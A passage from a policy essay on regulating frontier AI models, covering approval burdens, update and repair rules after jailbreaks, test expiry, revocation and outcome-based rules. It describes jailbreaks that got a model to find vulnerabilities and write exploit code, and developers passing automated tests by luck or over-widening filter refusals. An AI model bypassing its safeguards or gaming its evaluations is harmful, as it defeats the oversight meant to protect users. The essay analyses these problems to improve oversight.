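All of these models go on sale if an evaluator has to prove danger, but none do if the developer has to prove that the chance of danger is below 1 per cent, because passing the test is not strong enough evidence. The test would have to catch about 91 per cent of dangerous models for a pass to satisfy the stricter rule. With a nearly perfect test, the two rules would lead to almost the same decisions.

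FDA-style approval partly answers the critics because it puts the burden of proving safety on the developer. But if no test is good enough, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. Some of the critics would welcome that. People who want most models to be approved after a delay need better tests before they can adopt the rule, which may be one reason *Certified Safe* recommends so much preparation.

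Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists. In 1962, when Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked, the FDA had already been reviewing new drugs for more than two decades. Similarly, evaluators who develop methods now could make a stricter AI law possible later. This is plausible, but evaluators would still depend on developers. A legal right of access to models would reduce that dependence, as would preventing developers from replacing their evaluators.

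### Whether an agency can hire enough expertise

Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to develop the tools for overseeing AI, many of which will use AI. If they are right, an AI regulator modeled on the FDA would have to judge evidence its reviewers did not fully understand, and would probably fall back on tests that are easy to check.

The US AI Safety Institute offers some evidence against this. In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, Ball, who generally distrusts central regulators, credits it with outstanding technical staff and agreements to test leading developers' models before release. But on the first day of the second Trump administration, the White House suggested in a memo that agencies consider firing recent hires, who made up almost the entire institute. The administration later clarified that this was not an order.

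Ball wanted to preserve the institute partly because it had no regulatory powers. An agency that only tests models cannot delay a release or lock in a method, but it also cannot act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute is in a similar position. Its record of bypassing models' safeguards suggests that a government can recruit capable testers if it tries.

Licensing private evaluators would reduce the government's need for expertise without removing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to determine that every element of an evaluator's plan was adequate, and later judge whether its methods had become obsolete. Officials who could do this well could probably test models themselves. The bill provides for panels of outside experts to advise on licences, but those experts may come from the companies whose models the evaluators check.

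Private evaluators would have the same difficulty. Ball expects them to recruit from AI developers, whose former employees may still own shares. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares or limiting how many can come from the industry. Strict limits would make evaluators more independent but probably less skilled. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market mathematically, adds that AI companies might buy promising evaluators.

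Any of these bodies would have an easier task because there are only a few leading AI developers, whereas some of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied oversee thousands of organisations. A hundred good specialists could examine each developer closely, so a government or a licensed evaluator would not need a large workforce, though it would have to compete with the developers' salaries.

### Whether a bad approval is worse than a delay

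The remaining disagreement is about which mistake costs more. Suppose a model has a chance *q* of causing a disaster that would cost *H*, and that a further review has a chance *d* of discovering the problem in time. The review is worth the wait if

*qdH* > *D*

where *D* is what society loses by getting the model later.

Suppose *q* is 1 per cent and *d* is 50 per cent. The FRONTIER Act counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in damage. For a $1 billion disaster, the review is worth $5 million, and delaying a model that millions of people would use by a few days could easily cost more. For a $1 trillion disaster, the same review is worth $5 billion and could justify a wait of months. Two people who agree about how well evaluators work can therefore disagree about whether to require approval, because one thinks the worst case is a costly cyberattack and the other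 thinks it is far worse.

If the new version repairs a known danger, delay leaves people exposed to it, as it did for federal users of OpenSSL, and *D* can be larger than any harm the review might prevent. *H* is smaller for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, than for one whose weights anyone can download.

The medical device evidence gives some support to both sides. Lighter rules brought more new products but seemed to improve safety only for long-established types of device, so the safety benefit may not extend to large language models, which are new. But medical device regulators can learn from decades of injury reports about products that change slowly, while much of what a long review finds about one AI model may not apply to the next.

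## Update, exception and expiry rules for AI approvals

A regulator that approves an AI model must also decide what happens when the developer changes it. Suppose that a week after an approved chatbot goes on sale, a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets past its safety filter. The developer retrains the filter, and the jailbreak stops working. But the new filter also treats some unrelated questions differently, and nobody yet knows whether the differences matter.

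### One repair under three rules

This example uses invented numbers to compare the rules. People use the bypass to get 100 harmful answers a day. The retrained filter has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious new fault, such as blocking urgent questions about poisoning, that would cause 200 harmful responses a day. A full official review takes 30 days and finds 80 per cent of such faults. If testing and review both miss a fault, users' complaints expose it 60 days after release.

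If the developer needs a new approval before release, the bypass stays open for 30 days and produces 3,000 harmful responses. A faulty filter then has only a 2 per cent chance of reaching users, which adds 240 harmful responses on average (0.02 × 60 × 200).

If the developer can release the repair at once and have it reviewed afterwards, the bypass closes immediately, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a faulty filter will reach users. The review usually exposes the fault after 30 days. Otherwise, users expose it after 60 days, so the fault lasts 36 days on average. The expected number of harmful responses is 720 (0.10 × 36 × 200).

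Under a pre-approved change plan, like those the FDA accepts for medical devices, the developer runs tests that the regulator has already agreed to. Suppose the tests take two days and catch half the serious faults. The bypass produces another 200 harmful responses in that time. No official reviews the change itself, so a fault that passes the tests lasts 60 days, and the expected harm from faults is 600 harmful responses (0.05 × 60 × 200).

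| Rule | Delay | Chance that a serious new fault reaches users | Harm from the bypass | Expected harm from a new fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New approval before release | 30 days | 2% | 3,000 | 240 | 3,240 |
| Release first, review later | None | 10% | 0 | 720 | 720 |
| Pre-approved change plan | 2 days | 5% | 200 | 600 | 800 |

The plan helps only if it covers the repair. A plan that allowed the developer to retrain the filter on new examples of misuse would cover this repair. If the repair required changing the model's weights instead, the developer would probably still have to wait 30 days.

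More generally, let *a* be the daily harm from the bypass, *h* the daily harm from a new fault, *p* the chance that the repair contains one, and *d* the chance that the review would catch it. Releasing first does less harm than waiting for approval when

*a* > *pdh*

In the example the right-hand side is 16, so waiting would be better only if the bypass caused fewer than 16 harmful answers a day. The formula does not include the length of the review because both risks last as long as the review does. Waiting leaves the bypass open for that time, and early release exposes users to a fault that the review would have caught. A faster review therefore reduces the harm under both rules without changing which is better.

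A regulator can also combine the rules. If the developer runs the two-day tests, releases the repair and then submits it for review, and the review catches 80 per cent of the faults that the tests missed, the total drops to 560. The model doesn't account for people sharing bypasses, which may make *a* grow quickly, or for repairs that fail review and have to be revised and resubmitted.

Something similar happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, except that users lost all access to the model while Anthropic worked on the fix. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the side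 effect in the example is realistic.

Withdrawing a model closes a bypass at once without exposing anyone to an untested repair, but it also deprives every legitimate user of the product. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much attackers gain from the bypass (*a*). The government considered the bypass a threat to national security, but Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. If so, attackers gained almost nothing from the bypass.

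### Letting urgent repairs out first

Federal users of OpenSSL waited about three and a half months for a repair that already existed. A rule allowing urgent repairs before review, like the one FedRAMP now has for cloud services, would prevent this, but someone has to decide which repairs are urgent.

Anthropic and several partners have drafted a five-level scale (0 to 4) for this purpose. A bypass's score depends on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A bypass that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0, whatever its other scores.

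*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, receive reports of jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and grade its danger. The response would depend on the grade and could range from a simple patch to cutting off public access to the model.

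An outside grader is preferable because a developer has reasons to grade both too high and too low. A high grade lets it release a change without waiting, while a low grade helps it keep a flawed model on sale. Anthropic's draft partly addresses the second problem by letting officials or developers raise a calculated score but not lower it, though this helps little if the developer also calculates the score.

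A developer could also slip an unrelated change into an urgent repair. FIPS 140 laboratories check that repairs to published vulnerabilities contain no other security changes. This check is harder with a retrained model, but a regulator could require the developer to keep the old version so that testers can compare the two.

The easiest way to repair a filter is often to make it block more. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A developer could keep widening this margin to close each new bypass, until the product became much less useful to people such as network defenders. Developers should therefore have to report how often a repaired filter blocks harmless requests, as well as how often it blocks harmful ones.

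### Exceptions with a deadline

The developer may want to replace a test the regulator requires with a better one. Dai could not get an exception for Crypto++, and BMW and Volkswagen waited more than four years for an answer about their headlamps. A deadline of, say, 60 days would at least force the regulator to decide.

The rule also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If silence counts as refusal, the deadline achieves nothing. If it counts as approval, a developer can submit thousands of pages and hope the reviewers run out of time. A compromise would let the developer start a limited trial, running the new test alongside the old one or using a new safeguard for a small share of conversations.

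The exception should also end on a fixed date, perhaps after a year. By then the developer would have evidence about how the new method worked. If the evidence was good, the regulator could change the rule for everyone, so competitors would not each have to apply. If it was bad, the exception would lapse without anyone having to take the blame for cancelling it. A developer could still abuse this by applying for repeated renewals, so each renewal should require new evidence. PCI DSS assessors already review compensating controls every year.

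### Written reasons and an appeal

In 2006 OpenSSL's sponsor complained that the software had lost its validation for unexplained reasons. The order that took Fable 5 offline twenty years later was no easier for outsiders to understand. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as an order requiring one company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to two of its models. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercut global safety.

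If the regulator explains its decision only in a secret letter to one company, other developers don't learn what to avoid. Requiring it to publish its reasons would let them check their own models for the same weakness. It would also make it harder for officials to refuse a repair merely because it was unfamiliar. The regulator could withhold the technical details until the developer had fixed the problem, since attackers might learn the bypass from a full explanation.

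An appeal would let an independent panel correct mistakes. A developer could use an appeal to keep a dangerous model on sale for months, so a withdrawal order should stay in force during the appeal and the panel should have to decide within days. It should decide appeals about refused repairs just as quickly, because users remain exposed to the original flaw in the meantime.

Some developers may be afraid to appeal. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic relies heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which open hostility with the administration could have complicated. A company in that position might accept a decision it considered wrong. Publishing the reasons for a decision would still help, because journalists and rival developers could criticise them.

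### When tests should expire

The 90-day password rule lasted long after evidence had accumulated against it because nobody had to justify keeping it. If a required test had an expiry date, it would lapse unless the regulator renewed it and explained why.

The expiry date would have to be early. FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted only fourteen months, so a two-year limit would have been too long. An event could also trigger expiry, such as the test's answers leaking or all the leading models getting nearly perfect scores.

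The severity scale that Anthropic helped draft shows how a test can become outdated even if models do not change. Its example is Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used software. A bypass that let a model find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have received a high rating. The same bypass would get a 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so a regulator that still failed models for finding it would not be protecting anyone.

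Developers could exploit expiry dates by fighting every replacement test in court or through lobbying until the old test lapsed, then selling models without any test. Keeping the old test until a new one was ready would prevent this, but it could also lock in an outdated test. Until it adopted a new test, the regulator could instead require developers to provide their own evidence about the same risk. That evidence would probably be weaker than results from a good official test, but more informative than a good score on a useless test.

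When certificates expire, vendors must send even unchanged products back to the laboratory to stay certified, as with FIPS 140-2. This would rarely matter for leading AI models, which developers replace within months.

### Revocation after incidents

Careless firms have little to fear from a certifying body that rarely revokes certificates, like TRUSTe. But a sudden revocation can hurt users, as OpenSSL's federal users found in 2007.

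Regulators might revoke approvals more readily if they could do it in stages. The government allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again several days before the public got Fable 5 back. A regulator could apply the same steps in reverse, first ordering a repair, then limiting the model to vetted customers, and withdrawing it only if those measures failed. It should also test the bypass on other models, as CNAS recommends, because withdrawing one product achieves little if attackers can get the same help from its competitors.

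The main danger is that developers will hide incidents. Suppose that reporting a serious bypass carries a 20 per cent chance of losing approval for a month, at a cost of $500 million, and that hiding it carries a 5 per cent chance of being caught. Reporting costs $100 million on average, so the penalty for hiding an incident would have to exceed $2 billion to make reporting cheaper. If the regulator revoked approval after only 2 per cent of reported incidents, the penalty would only have to exceed $200 million. Leniency towards developers that report promptly may therefore work better than very large fines, although a developer could exploit it by reporting one bypass after another without fixing the underlying weakness.

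Competitors can abuse revocation too, as OpenSSL's rivals may have done in 2006, so an independent party should reproduce a reported problem before the regulator revokes an approval, except in an emergency.

### Legal protection for certified firms

Hospitals left infected machines unpatched partly because manufacturers feared breaking FDA rules. A promise not to penalise anyone who made a reasonable security repair might have helped. Jason Healey, a cybersecurity scholar at Columbia University, suggests a related safe harbour in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance* (2026). Regulators could let firms with strong security teams use newer methods in place of particular checklist items.

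Broader protection is more dangerous. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, discuss several forms of protection for firms that use officially approved compliance software. Such a firm might get fewer inspections, or a court might presume that it had complied unless someone showed otherwise. In the strongest form, using the software could count as conclusive proof of reasonable care and rule out negligence suits. They would deny protection to a firm that gave the software misleading information or knowingly manipulated it.

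That condition would not catch a firm that used the software honestly but ignored a danger the software does not measure. If the software counted as conclusive proof, it would shield firms from liability, like the certificates that protect banks.

A safer rule would protect developers from regulatory penalties but not from lawsuits by people they harm. In the filter example, the regulator could agree not to fine the developer for releasing an urgent repair before review, as long as the developer had run the agreed tests and reported the change. Somebody injured because the new filter blocked a question about poisoning could still sue. Developers would find this less attractive than full immunity, so fewer would volunteer for certification.

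### Outcome-based rules and New Zealand's leaky buildings

Most of these complications arise because the regulator has approved a particular version or method. An outcome-based rule would avoid them by specifying only the required result. For example, the regulator might allow at most one harmful answer in a million, and the developer could then repair its filter whenever and however it liked.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks performance standards have received too much uncritical praise. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), he points out that companies can cheat, as Volkswagen did for seven years on its diesel emissions. They can also design products around the test. American regulators originally tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and the resulting designs endangered children and smaller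 adults.

A rule can also do harm by pursuing a single aim. When the United States required child-resistant containers, adults struggled with them too, and some left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. An AI rule that counted only harmful answers could fail in the same way, because a chatbot that refuses most questions would pass.

A larger warning comes from New Zealand, which introduced an outcome-based building code in 1993 to encourage cheaper and better methods. Builders could still follow approved designs, or they could use "alternative solutions" shown to meet the code by tests, expert advice or comparisons with approved documents. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes the Mediterranean-style houses that became popular soon afterwards. They had no eaves to keep rain off the walls, and their seamless outer cladding often had no gap behind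 it for drainage. After 1995, the timber frames inside were often untreated. Wind drove rain through small cracks, the water could not get out, and the frames rotted.

The accounting firm PwC estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes had failed (range 22,000 to 89,000) and that repairs and related costs would total NZ$11.3 billion. Layton warns against treating this as the cost of the new code. The total is only about NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, some homes would have leaked under the old rules, and the flexible rules also allowed useful innovations. Layton does not rule out that the change was beneficial overall.

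May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, mainly blames how New Zealand enforced the code. The law did not require inspections during construction, and the code contained little about keeping out rain. Developers could choose a lenient council to build under, or hire a private certifier whose approval the council had to accept. Neither councils nor certifiers could judge the new cladding properly, and May describes the result as a race to the bottom.

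Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where builders worked under more detailed rules, but Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until Canada had updated its code. May concludes that New Zealand's problem would probably have arisen even under the old rules, but that officials would have caught it before it became a crisis. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* similarly criticises weak feedback between local councils and central authorities, and uncertainty about who should identify failures. New Zealand replaced its system in 2004 but kept outcome-based rules in a more conservative form, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

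By the time the damage was clear, many of the builders had gone out of business or disappeared, so homeowners sued the councils. The government eventually offered to share repair costs with councils and owners. Holding a firm responsible for results works only if the firm still exists and can pay when the results become known.

### Why outcomes are hard to measure in AI

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) argues that outcome-based rules work especially badly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance. All three are difficult for a general-purpose AI model, because experts disagree about which answers are harmful and a developer may never learn that somebody used an answer in a crime.

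The worst outcomes are also too rare to count. If a filter fails independently with probability *f* on each attempt, the chance of no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*f*. To be 95 per cent confident that a filter fails less than once in a million attempts, a tester would need about three million attempts without a failure.

A computer can make three million attempts to bypass a filter, but to show that the filter is secure, those attempts would have to resemble what attackers will try next month. Nobody can take a random sample of bypasses that don't exist yet, so a filter could block all three million attempts and still fail the first time somebody used a new technique.

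Some AI products do have measurable outcomes. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) say that AI-assisted brakes could reasonably be held to the same stopping test as other brakes. For general-purpose models, they prefer management-based rules. These require a company to write and follow a plan for finding and controlling risks, and an auditor or regulator can check that it does. In the worked example, the plan would describe how the developer tests, releases and monitors repairs to its filter.

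There is some evidence that management-based rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which toxic air pollution fell in states that required companies to plan for prevention, and foodborne illness fell after food processors had to identify where contamination could occur and control it. But a company can have a plan and mostly not carry it out. May describes a ConAgra beef plant that had repeated problems under the food rules from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat. Somebody therefore still needs to check the results, even if the measurements are incomplete.

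### Continuous testing and automated compliance

Healey describes a similar choice in cybersecurity between rules that are too specific and too vague. Pipeline operators had to patch critical flaws within 15 days, whatever their circumstances. The Pentagon told its suppliers to correct flaws "in a timely manner", so a company could patch within a month and then learn that it should have taken a week.

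Healey's proposed solution is continuous testing. Netflix shuts down parts of its own network at random, a practice called chaos engineering, so its engineers have to build systems that survive outages. A company that did this could show a regulator that it had recovered from ten outages that day, which is better evidence than a written recovery plan. Automated tools can also attack a company's systems continuously, whereas human testers usually come once or twice a year. Healey admits that most companies lack the skill and money for these methods. He also sits on the advisory board of a firm that sells continuous attack testing.

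Leading AI developers are better placed than most companies to test in this way, and could run a large set of attacks on every new version. If this cut the testing under the change plan in the worked example from two days to two hours, the harm from the bypass would drop from 200 harmful answers to about 8. But the expected harm from a new fault would stay at 600, because the faster tests would miss the same faults.

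O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to do much of the other work of complying with rules, such as writing reports and answering regulators' questions. A regulator's own AI system might tell a developer almost immediately whether a repair fitted its change plan, which would reduce the uncertainty that kept hospital machines unpatched. But software cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten a legally required waiting period.

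They also propose an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once software can do most of the work of complying. In their example, a law on exporting dangerous models would not take effect until a tool could identify those models with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent, for no more than $10,000 a model. This would protect small companies from a rule that only large ones could afford to follow. They acknowledge that dangerous models might be developed before the tool is.

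It would also be hard to tell when a tool was good enough. By the same calculation as for the filter, to be 95 per cent confident that the tool missed fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous models, an official would have to test it on about 300 such models without a single miss. There may never be that many to test, in which case the official would have to accept weaker evidence or leave the law inactive.

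Automation can also make a bad test worse. Running OpenSSL's algorithm tests more often would not have exposed the Dual EC bug, because every run used the same special mode.

Cheap, fast testing also makes it easier to pass by luck. If an unsafe filter has a 5 per cent chance of passing an automated test, a developer that tries 20 different unsafe versions has a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>), and could test them all in an afternoon. The regulator could require a record of every attempt, keep some tests secret and change them often. It would also need people to look for dangers that no one has listed yet, which is slow and expensive.

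### Failures and remedies

| Failure | Feature that repeats it | Feature that reduces it | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known flaw stays in use while a repair waits | Every change needs a new approval | Quick tests, release, then review | More faulty repairs reach users |
| A better method cannot get permission | Petitions with no deadline | A deadline, and exceptions that expire | More reviewers, and some weak substitutes |
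| Developers cannot tell what the regulator wants | Secret orders | Published reasons and a quick appeal | Staff time, and some risk of helping attackers |
| An outdated test stays in force | A named test with no end date | Expiry unless the regulator renews it | Frequent new tests, with weaker evidence in between |
| Careless firms keep their approval | Revocation so drastic that nobody uses it | Staged limits, with leniency for prompt reports | Some dangerous models stay on sale longer |
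| A certificate protects a firm from its victims | Immunity from lawsuits | Protection only from fines for urgent repairs | Fewer volunteers for certification |
| Untested methods spread | Outcome-based rules that nobody can check | Limited trials and central monitoring | Good methods spread more slowly |
| Repeated tests miss the same fault | A fixed set of automated checks | Changing tests and human investigators | Scarce experts, and less predictable rules |
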